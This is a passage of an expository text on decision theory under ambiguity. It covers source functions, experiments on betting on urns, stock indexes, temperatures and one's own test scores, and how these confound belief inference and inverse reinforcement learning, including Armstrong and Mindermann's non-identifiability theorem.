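She would rather bet on the index when the event is unlikely and on the temperature when it is likely. Someone who saw only her bets on unlikely events would conclude that she enjoys foreign investments, while someone who saw only her bets on likely events would conclude that she dislikes them. An observer who also mistook matching probabilities for beliefs would think she gave a 25% chance to a market move that she considers 10% likely.

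Most real actions have more than two possible outcomes. The usual extension, *rank-dependent utility*, orders the outcomes from best to worst and weights each one by how much the curve rises when its probability is added to that of the better outcomes. If the index leaves Nadia with one of three equally likely payoffs, she gives the best a weight of 11/30, the middle one 5/30 and the worst 14/30. Expected utility would give each of them 10/30. Her insensitivity raises the weights of the best and worst payoffs and halves the weight of the middle one.

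### Urns, share prices and temperatures

Abdellaoui and colleagues measured source functions in two experiments. In one, 67 students bet on draws from two urns with eight balls each. The known urn held one ball of each of eight colors. The unknown urn held balls of the same colors, but some colors might appear several times and others not at all. The students chose between sure amounts of money and bets that paid €25 if the ball drawn had one of the listed colors. The researchers calculated decision weights from the amount at which each student switched and an estimate of that student's utility for money. Within each urn, bets on the same number of colors had about the same value whichever colors they were, as the assumption of consistency within a source requires. The researchers excluded one student whose answers violated this assumption.

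With only one winning color, the median weight was 0.19 for both urns. With seven winning colors, it was 0.94 for the known urn and 0.82 for the unknown one. The unknown urn had significantly lower weights only when more than half of the colors won. At exactly half, which is Ellsberg's case, the medians were 0.50 and 0.48, and the difference was not quite significant. In this experiment, people avoided the unknown urn mainly when they were likely to win, a pattern that a single number for ambiguity aversion would not have shown.

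The researchers calculated a and b from decision weights rather than from matching probabilities, so known chances have their own indexes. Insensitivity was 0.19 for the known urn and 0.31 for the unknown one, while pessimism was −0.08 for the known urn and 0.04 for the unknown one. Both differences were significant. The students' utility for money was nearly linear and had the same shape for both urns, which favors modeling the difference between the urns with different weights.

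The other experiment used natural sources. Sixty-two students made bets about a day some three months ahead, on the CAC40 (the main French stock index), the temperature in Paris and the temperature in a distant country. The experimenters measured beliefs with the method used for subject 9's test score, but went on to split each half of the range in two again. Half of the students had a chance of being paid for one of their choices. Lines fitted to the average weights in this paid group gave the following results:

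| Source | Insensitivity (a) | Pessimism (b) | Weight at a 12.5% probability | Weight at an 87.5% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| CAC40 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

The students were significantly more pessimistic about each of the three natural sources than about known chances. The differences in insensitivity between sources were not significant, so the order of the sources in that column means little. Pessimism also seems to be partly a personal trait, since students who were more pessimistic about known chances tended to be more pessimistic about the other sources too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.86.

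For some individuals, the differences between sources were much larger than these averages. One student, who spent almost two hours on the questions, had a = 0.78 and b = 0.12 for the temperature in Paris but a = 0.75 and b = 0.55 for the foreign temperature. On the fitted lines, an event he considered as likely as not had a weight of 0.44 for Paris and about 0.23 for the foreign country.

The researchers found no significant differences between sources among the 31 students who were not paid. These students' answers were noisier, which may have hidden real differences. Still, the result is a reason for caution about estimating source functions from hypothetical questions.

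### An axiomatic basis, and matching one source to another

For decades, economists used source functions without knowing exactly which patterns of choice these functions require. *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) identifies those patterns. It begins with two ways of comparing sources that refer only to choices, not to probabilities.

The comparison for *source preference* uses bets for and against an event. Suppose a person is indifferent between betting on an event from source A and one from source C. She prefers source C if, in every such case, she finds betting against the C event at least as good as betting against the A event. By this definition, Nadia prefers Lyon's temperature to the foreign index, even though she picks the index for long shots. The comparison for *insensitivity* divides each source into three events instead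 of two. Roughly, a source is more insensitive if an event gains more weight when it moves from the middle outcome to the best or worst one.

The main theorem requires that a person not prefer a source to itself. Under the definition of source preference, this means that someone who is indifferent between betting on E and betting on F must also be indifferent between betting against E and betting against F. A similar condition applies to divisions into three events. If a person's choices meet both conditions, along with some technical ones, she acts as if she had a single set of probabilities for the source and a single curve that turns them into weights. An observer could therefore test whether a student has consistent probabilities for exam scores before trying to estimate them. The technical conditions are demanding, since it must be possible to divide the events as finely as one likes.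 The theory also covers only gains.

Baillon and colleagues also proved that two sources have the same source function if a person likes them equally and is equally insensitive to them. The theorem is a good reason to describe attitudes with two properties, but it does not justify the straight line, because it concerns the whole curve. Ellsberg's urns can reveal only how much a person likes each source. A person with a = 0.5 and b = 0 for the unknown urn would be indifferent between the urns at even odds and would seem to have no attitude to ambiguity, yet she would treat a 90% chance of winning from the unknown urn as if it were 70%.

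The theory also gives a central place to a function φ that translates probabilities from one source directly into those of another. For a probability p in source A, φ(p) is the probability in source C that makes a bet equally attractive:

w_A(p) = w_C(φ(p))

For Nadia, a 50% chance on the foreign index is as good as a 44% chance on the temperature in Lyon. A 10% chance on the index is as good as a 22% chance on the temperature, and a 90% chance on the index is as good as a 67% chance on the temperature.

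Gutierrez and Kemel introduced this function, and they read their premiums for local temperatures and presidents from it at 50%. They were addressing a problem with matching probabilities, which express attitudes in terms of known chances. Two people may feel differently about a known chance of 60%, so the same gap can mean more to one than to the other. Matching one natural source to another avoids this problem and needs no estimate of utility or of the curve for known chances. Baillon and colleagues then showed that the shape of φ is enough to tell which source a person prefers and which one she is less sensitive to.

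### Rival models of the same choices

Other models of ambiguity divide the effect between beliefs and attitudes in different ways. A program that infers beliefs from choices has to use one of these divisions, and the beliefs it infers depend on which one its designers picked.

| Model | What the person believes | What belongs to attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Source functions | One probability for each event | A separate curve for each source |
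| Sets of priors | A range of probabilities | The weight given to the worst and best cases |
| Smooth second-order beliefs | A weight for every possible probability | How much the person minds the spread |
| Two-stage model | Judged probabilities that need not add up to 1 | The curve for known chances |
| Ambiguity threshold | A probability and the amount of evidence behind it | The point at which liking turns into dislike |

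Choosing between source functions and sets of priors is especially awkward because they can fit the same bets perfectly. Take the event on the foreign index that Nadia treats like a 65% lottery. According to her source function, she gives it a probability of 90% but responds weakly to that figure. She could instead have a vague belief that the probability lies anywhere from 45% to 95%. If she gives the lowest figure a weight of 0.6 and the highest a weight of 0.4, the result is again 65%. The same translation works at every probability, so no bet with two outcomes could distinguish the two descriptions. The width of the range equals her insensitivity index of 0.5, and the weight on the worst case is ½(1 + b/a), or 0.6.

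They would still lead to different advice. If Nadia's belief is vague, more data about the market might narrow the range and make her bolder. If she has a definite belief but responds to it weakly, the data may change little.

The pure worst-case rule, max-min expected utility, is easier to reject. It puts all the weight on the lowest probability, which makes b equal to a. A range cannot have a negative width, so b can never be negative, and the rule therefore cannot describe subject 9's preference for betting on herself. It also cannot describe Nadia's liking for long shots. A model that uses sets of priors must put some weight on the best case to account for these choices.

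The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, has the same structure as the recursive expected utility described earlier. Suppose a person thinks an urn contains either 30% or 70% red balls and considers both equally likely. For a bet on red with a prize of utility 1, she works out the expected utility under each possibility, 0.3 and 0.7, and then applies a curve that penalizes spread. With a square-root curve, she averages √0.3 and √0.7 to get about 0.692. Squaring this gives 0.479, so the bet is worth as much to her as a lottery with a 47.9% chance of winning the same prize. A bet on black has the same value, so she prefers a known 50% chance to either bet, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

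This model explains learning naturally, since new evidence reduces the spread. Its weakness is that a curve that penalizes spread does so at every probability, so it can't explain why Nadia finds an ambiguous long shot more attractive than a lottery with the same average chance. Baillon and colleagues regard this as a general fault of models that tie ambiguity attitudes to outcomes rather than events. They cite two studies in which source functions predicted best and a third in which source functions fitted better than the smooth model. Two of *Source Theory*'s four authors each took part in one of these three studies, so more tests by outsiders would help. The preprint that favored recursive expected utility compared it only with the max-min rule.

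The two-stage model attributes source dependence to people's beliefs. People first judge how likely an event is, and their judgments of red and black in the unknown urn may add up to less than 100%. They then treat each judgment like a known probability. Researchers usually ask people for these judgments, whereas they infer the probabilities used with source functions from choices. Some economists instead model people as having a different utility function for each source. In that description, Nadia's beliefs are ordinary probabilities, but how much she values money depends on the source.

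The last model in the table is meant to work without separate sources. It measures ambiguity by how much a person could still learn about the odds. If every proportion of red balls is equally likely, the variance of the unknown probability is 1/12, or about 0.083. After eight draws with replacement, two of them red, it falls to about 0.019. Someone might like bets with a variance below 0.05 and dislike those above it, which would explain why the same person accepts familiar ambiguous bets and avoids unfamiliar ones. A learning program using this model could predict attitudes to a new source from the evidence available about it. But the amount of evidence cannot explain why most of Heath and Tversky's participants would rather bet on tomorrow's share price than on yesterday's.

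### What counts as one source

The usefulness of source functions depends on how events are grouped into sources. Baillon and colleagues usually let the analyst choose the groups, much as an economist decides which goods to treat as one commodity. They also allow the groups to be inferred from the data, so that a source is any collection of events within which a person's choices are consistent. An analyst may put a driver's skill and the day's traffic into one group when the driver feels differently about them. Inferring the groups from the data can produce so many small groups that the model could fit any choices and therefore makes no predictions.

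Ellsberg's other famous problem shows that the two approaches can disagree. As Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe it, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". There is one urn and one draw, so by the usual definition there is one source. But no source function can fit both preferences:

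1. Since the curve always rises, preferring red to black means that P(red) > P(black).
2. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).
3. Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first step.

Economists can repair the model by treating the draw as a combination of two sources, one that determines whether the ball is red and another that determines whether a non-red ball is black or yellow. The formula w_S(P(E)) then no longer gives the weight of black, because black depends on both sources, so the model needs a rule for combining them. Many everyday events also depend on several sources. For example, whether a new restaurant succeeds depends on the owner's cooking, the local economy and the competition.

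Consistency can also fail because of how people perceive events. Abdellaoui and colleagues expected people to give too little probability to a single wide range of temperatures compared with an event made up of separate ranges, as an earlier experiment by Baillon had found. Their own tests used only single ranges. Even so, one of the six combinations of source and payment, hypothetical bets on foreign temperatures, failed a test, and they left it out of the analysis. With so many tests, one failure could easily be due to chance. The other five combinations passed, but this is not strong evidence of consistency, because tests with only 31 students per group could have missed moderate violations.

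When consistency fails, the decision weights W(E) still describe a person's choices, but they cannot be derived from a single set of probabilities. In the urn with three colors, a program that learned only from bets on one color would infer that black is less likely than red, while a program that learned only from bets on two colors would infer that black is more likely. More bets of the same kind would strengthen either inference.

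## Why the same choices fit different beliefs and values

When two descriptions of a person predict exactly the same choices, collecting more choices does not help tell them apart. Economists call this a problem of *identification*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible value for it. The students who bet on their own test scores made enough different choices to rule out several explanations of their behavior, but more bets of the same kind, however many, would not rule out others.

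### What the students believed about their scores

As with subject 9, the researchers first found the score that each student thought she had an even chance of reaching. They then split the range further in the same way to find four more cutoffs, which she thought she had a 12.5%, 25%, 75% and 87.5% chance of reaching. Each comparison was between two bets on the test, so a general liking for such bets could not affect which one she chose. Next, the researchers measured her matching probability for reaching each cutoff. The prize was always €100, and ten participants played out one of their choices for real.

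The researchers fitted a smooth probability distribution to each set of answers and calculated the score it implied. On average, the students had answered 55.4% of the questions correctly. An analyst using the standard theory would take the matching probabilities as beliefs, infer that the students expected 54.7%, and conclude that they judged themselves accurately. The comparisons between test bets imply that they expected only 50.1%. So the students underestimated themselves by 5.3 points on average, and their liking for bets on themselves hid 4.6 points of that. *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* reports a similar pattern when students bet on their rank, although there the gap between average belief and reality could be due to chance. The published version, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Gutierrez (2024), *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior When Betting on Oneself*, reaches the same main conclusion,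 that optimistic attitudes offset pessimistic beliefs.

The lotteries also made the students look less sure of their scores than they were. The students' matching probabilities rose more slowly than their beliefs, so an observer who treats those probabilities as beliefs will infer too wide a spread of expected scores.

In a second experiment, 361 people completed an online version with either 20 of the easiest puzzles or 20 of the hardest, for prizes of $5. The main analysis covers the 289 who answered at least four of five comprehension questions correctly.

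| Test | Actual average score | Average score people expected | Average lottery matched to a believed 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed puzzles | 55.4% | 50.1% | 68.9% |
| Easy puzzles | 83.9% | 72.3% | 62.4% |
| Hard puzzles | 20.8% | 42.1% | 55.5% |

People underestimated their scores on the easy test and overestimated them on the hard one, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Their attitudes were optimistic on both tests, but more so on the easy one. Optimism therefore hid some of the underconfidence on the easy test and added to the overconfidence on the hard one. For the median person, the effect of attitude was about a third as large as the error in belief on the easy test and about a fifth as large on the hard one, which was enough to mislead anyone who ignored it. Because attitudes changed with the difficulty of the puzzles, a correction estimated on one test would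 have been wrong for the other.

The same people also bet on an urn that held 100 balls of four colors in unknown proportions. When they believed they had a 25% chance of winning, 59% preferred the urn to a lottery with the same odds, but at 50% and at 75%, about 62% preferred the lottery. In the easy condition, 78% of people were more optimistic about their own score than about the urn. In the hard condition, 57% were, which could be due to chance, although the difference between the average attitudes was significant. People always bet on the urn last, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison.

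Attitudes toward risk can distort measured confidence. In *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2016) asked people to state their confidence in their own performance and also to choose the amount of cash they valued as much as a bet on that performance. The stated answers showed the hard-easy effect. The cash amounts suggested that people were generally underconfident, but much less so once the researchers took risk attitudes into account.

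The distinction matters for helping people, because feedback about past results may correct a mistaken belief but may do little for a person who judges her chances correctly and likes betting on herself. Outside the laboratory, economists have inferred chief executives' optimism from how long the executives hold their stock options. But they can't tell from the date of sale alone whether an executive who held on for years expected the share price to rise or was comfortable with a risk that depended on their own work.

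### Why no set of probabilities fits the bets

Consider a student whose answers match the averages in the first experiment. She finds a bet on reaching the middle cutoff as good as a 68.9% lottery. Since she likes a bet on missing it just as much, that bet must also be as good as a 68.9% lottery if her choices are consistent. An observer who treats matching probabilities as beliefs then has

P(reach) + P(miss) = 0.689 + 0.689 = 1.378

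but exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities must add up to 1. The observer cannot repair this by supposing that she thinks highly of her ability. A higher estimate of her ability would make a bet on reaching the cutoff more attractive and a bet on missing it less attractive, whereas she finds both better than a coin toss. In Ellsberg's unknown urn the contradiction runs the other way, with a total below 1.

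The other cutoffs lead to the same conclusion if equally likely events from the test are equally attractive. The matching probabilities for chances of 25% and 75% add up to 1.29, and those for 12.5% and 87.5% add up to 1.15.

Heath and Tversky warn against reading beliefs directly from bets. Read that way, the student's bets would mean that she is 69% sure she reached the cutoff and 69% sure she missed it, so her beliefs would not add up to 1. Someone may know that the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled deck is 1 in 52 and still give it more weight than that when betting. Likewise, Ellsberg's bettors may prefer to bet on red from the known urn without thinking that red is likelier there. Heath and Tversky point out that the standard theory makes three separate assumptions: that a person's stated probabilities are consistent, that her choices follow expected utility, and that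 the probabilities implied by her choices agree with the ones she states. Evidence against the second assumption is not evidence against the first.

### Why a taste for winning by skill does not fit either

The student's values might explain her bets instead. She may want €100 more when she earns it through her own performance. Suppose such a win is worth *k* times as much as winning €100 from a lottery. If she takes known odds at face value, the matching probability is then *k* times her believed probability, and her answer at 50% requires *k* = 1.378. Alternatively, she may enjoy betting on herself whether she wins or loses, which would add 0.189 to the matching probability at every believed probability. Both explanations fit the middle cutoff exactly, so they have to be tested against the other four.

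| Believed chance | Average matching probability | Predicted from a bonus for skilled wins | Predicted from a fixed pleasure in playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 33.4% | 17.2% | 31.4% |
| 25% | 50.4% | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| 50% | 68.9% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| 75% | 78.4% | 103.4% | 93.9% |
| 87.5% | 81.5% | 120.6% | 106.4% |

A prediction above 100% means that she would rather bet on her score than take €100 for certain, but the average student would have given up an 87.5% chance on her own score for an 81.5% lottery. The bonus explanation also predicts only about half the observed figure at a believed chance of 12.5%. Replacing face-value odds with the average weights for known chances from the share-price and temperature experiment raises that prediction to about 22%, but the explanation still predicts that a bet at 87.5% is worth slightly more than €100 for certain. The fixed-pleasure explanation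 does better for unlikely events, but it fails because it requires matching probabilities to rise one for one with beliefs, and a straight line through the five averages has a slope of about 0.62.

A source function can have this slope. The line is roughly m = 0.32 + 0.62P, which gives an insensitivity index of 0.38 and a pessimism index of −0.25. The earlier pessimism figure of −0.38 for the average student came from the middle cutoff alone, where the averages lie above the line. We should expect this model to fit better than its rivals because it has two adjustable numbers and they have one each.

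A fairer rival would let both winning and losing have a special value when the bet is on oneself. If winning is worth *v* and losing is worth *l*, on a scale where a lottery win is worth 1 and a lottery loss 0, then

m = l + (v − l)P

This is also a straight line, and it fits the averages exactly as well as the source function does, with *l* = 0.32 and *v* = 0.93. But it implies strange preferences. For the person choosing, losing a bet on herself would be almost a third as good as winning €100 from a lottery, and winning the bet would be slightly worse than winning the lottery. In Heath and Tversky's account, however, credit should raise *v* above 1 and blame should push *l* below 0, which would make the line steeper than one for one. Credit could still explain the shallow slope if it depends on the cutoff, since reaching a very high score is more impressive than avoiding a very low one.

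The online experiment gives another reason to doubt that people get a fixed pleasure from betting on themselves. In the first experiment, an extra 0.189 chance of winning €100 is worth about €19. Someone who got €19 worth of enjoyment from betting on herself would always choose the test over a lottery for $5, even a certain $5. Yet the matching probabilities for the $5 prizes were somewhat lower than those for €100, and far below certainty. The comparison is rough because the participants and puzzles differed, but the test's appeal seems to have grown with the prize, as it would if the source changed the weight people gave to winning.

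### How a learner ranks the prizes wrongly

A mistaken account of these bets can also distort what a program learns about things that have nothing to do with tests. Suppose that the average student's utility for money is linear and that she takes known odds at face value. She can bet €100 on reaching her middle cutoff or €130 on a coin toss. To her, the bets are worth

0.689 × 100 = 68.9 on her score

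0.5 × 130 = 65 on the coin

so she bets on her score. A program that knows she considers both events equally likely, and assumes that equally likely events have equal weights, will infer that she wants the €100 more than the €130. It will make this mistake for any coin prize between €100 and about €138.

A programmer would notice the error at once if the prizes were money, but it is harder to spot when the program is supposed to learn the prizes' value. Suppose she would enjoy a weekend in Rome 30% more than one in Lisbon, but chooses a bet on her score that pays for Lisbon over a coin toss that pays for Rome. The program ranks Lisbon first, so when it later books her a trip with no uncertainty involved, it sends her to the city she likes less. Seeing her make the same choice a hundred times would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong ranking.

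If the program also had data on her choice between the two trips when both depended on the coin, it would learn that she prefers Rome. It would then have to explain why the test changes her choice, either by an attitude or by the value she places on winning through skill.

### When the value of a prize depends on the event

The calculations so far assume that €100 won on the test has the same value whatever the student's score. But the value of money often depends on what happens. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation may think her chances are even, yet prefer to bet €100 on her survival rather than on a coin toss, because the money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who ignored this would conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than to die. The economist Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage in a letter. Economists use the term *state-dependent utility*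 when how much a person values an outcome depends on which event occurs.

When utility is state-dependent, an observer can infer only the product of probability and utility from the student's bets. For each possible score *s*, let P(s) be her probability of getting it, and let D(s) be how much better it is for her to win the prize than not to win it when *s* is her score. The value of betting on a range of scores depends on the sum of P(s)D(s) over that range. Halving P(s) and doubling D(s) for one score leaves this sum unchanged. The probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1, but this doesn't affect which bets she prefers, so the observer can't detect the change from her choices.

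The bets on the middle cutoff are enough to show how much freedom this leaves. Treat losing as worth nothing and a lottery win as worth 1. The probability of each half of the score range, multiplied by the value of winning there, must then equal 0.689. Three very different students satisfy this:

| Believed chance of reaching the cutoff | Value of winning if she reaches it | Value of winning if she misses it |
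|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 2.30 |

One student doubts that she did well but would be delighted to win on merit. Another is confident and would value the money mainly as a consolation for a bad score. We cannot tell from the remaining cutoffs which student is the real one. Because the products add up across score ranges, all three lead to the same predictions as the bonus for skilled wins, which did not fit her choices. Letting her attach some value to losing restores the fit, but it requires the strange description above and still does not separate P(s) from D(s).

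The measured expectation of 50.1% therefore depends on the assumption that a student's attitude to the test is the same whether she bets on a good score or a bad one. Heath and Tversky's quiz gives some reason to question this. For half of the questions, they offered students a choice between a bet that their own answer was *wrong* and a lottery with matching odds. Students chose the bet against themselves only 40.5% of the time, and their confidence made no systematic difference. They may dislike betting against themselves, although Heath and Tversky note that students may also dislike bets that win on any of several answers.

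If the test takers felt the same way, the method would have overstated their confidence, and they would be even more underconfident than they seemed. Suppose a student values winning after a good score 1.5 times as much as winning after a bad one. She will be indifferent between the two bets when she thinks she has a 40% chance of reaching the cutoff, but the method will record 50%. If she instead valued the money more after a bad score, as consolation, the method would understate her confidence.

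In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) considers state-dependent utility the main problem for any attempt to infer beliefs from preferences, and argues that a complete solution must use preferences that choices don't reveal. The man in the example could say that he would rather his wife survived, even though no choice of his could bring it about. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) challenged the common views that every model of belief is equally exposed to the problem and that it can be solved only when people can influence the events in question.

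Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, meet the same difficulty in a theory of treatment decisions. If a decision maker ranks policies only within one fixed state of the world, many combinations of utility and belief fit her ranking. A high value may mean that she thinks an outcome is likely or that she cares about it a lot. They recover a unique utility function by also asking her to compare policies across different states, such as a policy in one city with another policy in a healthier city. These comparisons are more informative than ordinary choices among bets, but they rarely appear in the everyday behavior a program can observe.

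Some features of utility are easier to identify than beliefs. *A Separation of Utility and Beliefs Through Betting Consistency* uses midpoints between outcomes. Suppose a person's bets on one event imply that moving from €20 to €50 matters as much to her as moving from €50 to €90. If her bets on every other event imply the same midpoint, an analyst can work out the shape of her utility for money without knowing her beliefs. But a person who values every sum twice as much after a good score would also pass this test, because doubling all the values doesn't change the midpoints. The method does not determine her probabilities.

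A designer might also decide not to separate belief from value. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) do this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, where they model a machine that learns how to assist a person. They drop the assumption that utility is independent of the state of the world, and have the machine learn a single value for each action as a whole. In one of their examples, an employee of an online shop must decide whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse an immediate refund, or ask for the product back first. The right choice depends partly on whether the customer is telling the truth.

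A combined value is enough if the machine only has to act as the employee would in familiar cases. But suppose the shop discovers that 95% of these customers are honest. An employee who refused refunds because she thought most customers were lying would want to change her decisions, while one who knew they were honest but cared mainly about the shop's money might not. Their past refusals could be identical, so a machine that had learned only the combined value could not determine whether to change its behavior.

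Heath and Tversky wrote that if willingness to bet depends on more than how likely an event seems and how confident a person is in that estimate, then inferring beliefs from bets is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible". The experiment on test scores suggests this is too pessimistic for comparisons within one source, where a constant attitude toward the source cancels out. But it supports their doubt for comparisons between sources, which produced the misleading 54.7%.

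### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Forgetting, bad planning and temptation, like beliefs and source functions, affect how people act on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer from behavior that any of these might have influenced.

They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* R assigns each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behavior, and includes all the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behavior is a *policy* π, a list of what the person would do in every situation. An observer who knows the whole policy can learn nothing more by watching the person. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

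Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function.

Several pairs of planner and reward function fit the average student's choice of the €100 bet on her score over the €130 bet on a coin. She could want money and have a planner that gives extra weight to her own score. She could instead have a planner that weights the two events equally and a reward function that gives extra value to winning by skill. She could also want to lose as much as possible and have a planner that systematically picks the wrong bet. The theorem covers all of these pairs and many stranger ones.

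A machine that acts on the wrong reward function could do serious damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this damage by *regret*, the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward the machine's policy gets. They use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior would give it at least half the worst possible regret.

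The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They find three pairs that are almost as short as a description of the policy itself:

- The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
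- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the one just described.

In the first pair the person wants nothing, in the second she is perfectly rational in everything she does, and in the third she always does what she least wants. None of these pairs would help a machine serve her. A realistic pair has to account for how strong each bias is in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes realistic pairs more complex than the useless ones, citing the variety of human judgments about what is rational and the failure of past attempts to find a simple rule.

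The same choices also fit reversed values. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any realistic pair of planner and reward function, and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behavior is the same and the program is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives at most a weak reason to believe that a person wants what she seems to want rather than its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how differing beliefs can hide a reversed reward function. Alice holds three kings and two tens, counting the shared cards, and only a hand with four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the better one takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the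 four tens. Her reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites, but because her beliefs about Bob's hand also differ, she makes the same call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who draw conclusions from such evidence already assume a good deal about how others think.

### Replies to the theorem

In the reviews of the paper (2018) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer thought that the theorem about regret added little to Everitt's earlier result, and that the argument about simplicity depended on the strong assumption that a realistic pair remains complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The reviewer later found the reply on the second point convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper included no human data,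 and noted that existing methods often perform well even though they cannot guarantee finding the true reward. Good performance is a fair defense of IRL for imitating an expert at a task, but a weaker one when the aim is to learn what someone values and act on it in new circumstances, as it is for the program that books the trip to Lisbon.

A deeper objection is that the shortest description of everything a person would ever do, which is enormous as a complete list, may use her real goals and ways of thinking. The useless pairs contain the policy, so their shortest programs would then contain the realistic pair too, plus extra instructions. This objection depends on whether human behavior compresses best that way. A short program might instead describe the brain's mechanisms without separating goals from biases.

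Even if the objection succeeds, it is weaker against reversed values. Under the usual simplicity rule, each additional bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so if reversing the signs adds ten bits, the reversed pair is about a thousand times less probable than the original. But program length also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can easily add or remove ten bits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat pairs whose lengths differ by a small constant as equally complex.

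People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way of pursuing it. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few of them would let a machine learn the rest from data.

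The student's choices between bets on her test score identify her beliefs if her probabilities are consistent within the test and winning €100 is worth the same to her whatever her score. To use those bets to work out how she values the trips to Rome and Lisbon, a program also has to assume that a prize is worth the same to her whether she wins it by skill or by chance. Under that assumption, the extra 18.9 points in her matching probability reflect an attitude, and the program should remove them before it ranks the trips. Someone who thinks that winning by skill is part of what she wants could accept the same record of her choices and still reject the assumption.

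## Errors in inverse reinforcement learning when the source is ignored

When a program leaves out the source of uncertainty, the error in the values it learns follows a simple formula. Suppose a person can choose between a bet from source S, which pays a prize if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a chance option, such as a sum of cash or a lottery with stated odds. The prize has utility u for her, and the chance option is worth v. She gives the event a probability p, and m(p) is her matching probability for it. If she takes known odds at face value, the bet is worth m(p)u to her, and under the Boltzmann rule the log-odds of her choosing it are

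(m(p)u − v) / σ

The learner knows p, v and the noise σ, but it weights the event by its probability. It therefore looks for a utility û that makes (pû − v)/σ equal to the log-odds in the data, and finds

û = u × m(p)/p

The average matching probabilities in *Unpacking Overconfident Behavior* imply the following values of m(p)/p for bets on one's own test results:

| Believed chance | Score, mixed puzzles | Rank, mixed puzzles | Score, easy puzzles | Score, hard puzzles |
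|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.67 | 2.72 | not measured | not measured |
| 25% | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.01 | 1.69 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 75% | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 87.5% | 0.93 | 0.93 | not measured | not measured |

The learner overestimates the value of a prize that depends on an unlikely score by a factor of almost three, and slightly underestimates the value of a prize the student is nearly sure of winning. If one prize appeared only in unlikely bets and an equally good prize only in nearly certain ones, the learner would assign the first about 2.9 times the value of the second. The factor also varied considerably between students, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 for mixed puzzles at a believed chance of 50%.

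The error can even reverse the sign of the inferred utility when both options offer the same prize. When the average student believes she has a 50% chance of winning a bet on her score, she prefers it to a 60% lottery by (0.689 − 0.6)u = 0.089u. The learner uses 50% as the bet's chance of winning, so it solves (0.5 − 0.6)û = 0.089u and gets û = −0.89u, which would mean that she wants to avoid the prize.

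The factor does no harm when both options come from the same source and have the same probability. If a trip to Rome and a trip to Lisbon both depend on the student reaching her middle cutoff, the learner multiplies both utilities by 1.38 and still ranks the trips correctly. The learner can still misrank options from the same source if their probabilities differ, because a prize with a 12.5% chance has a different factor from one with a 50% chance.

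### Why more data does not help

When the average student again chooses between a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1 to her and a sure alternative worth 0.6, with σ = 0.1, she takes the bet about 71% of the time. After 100 such choices, the learner will typically estimate the prize's utility at about 1.38, with a margin of error of 0.09. After 10,000 choices, the margin shrinks to 0.009, but the estimate stays near 1.38.

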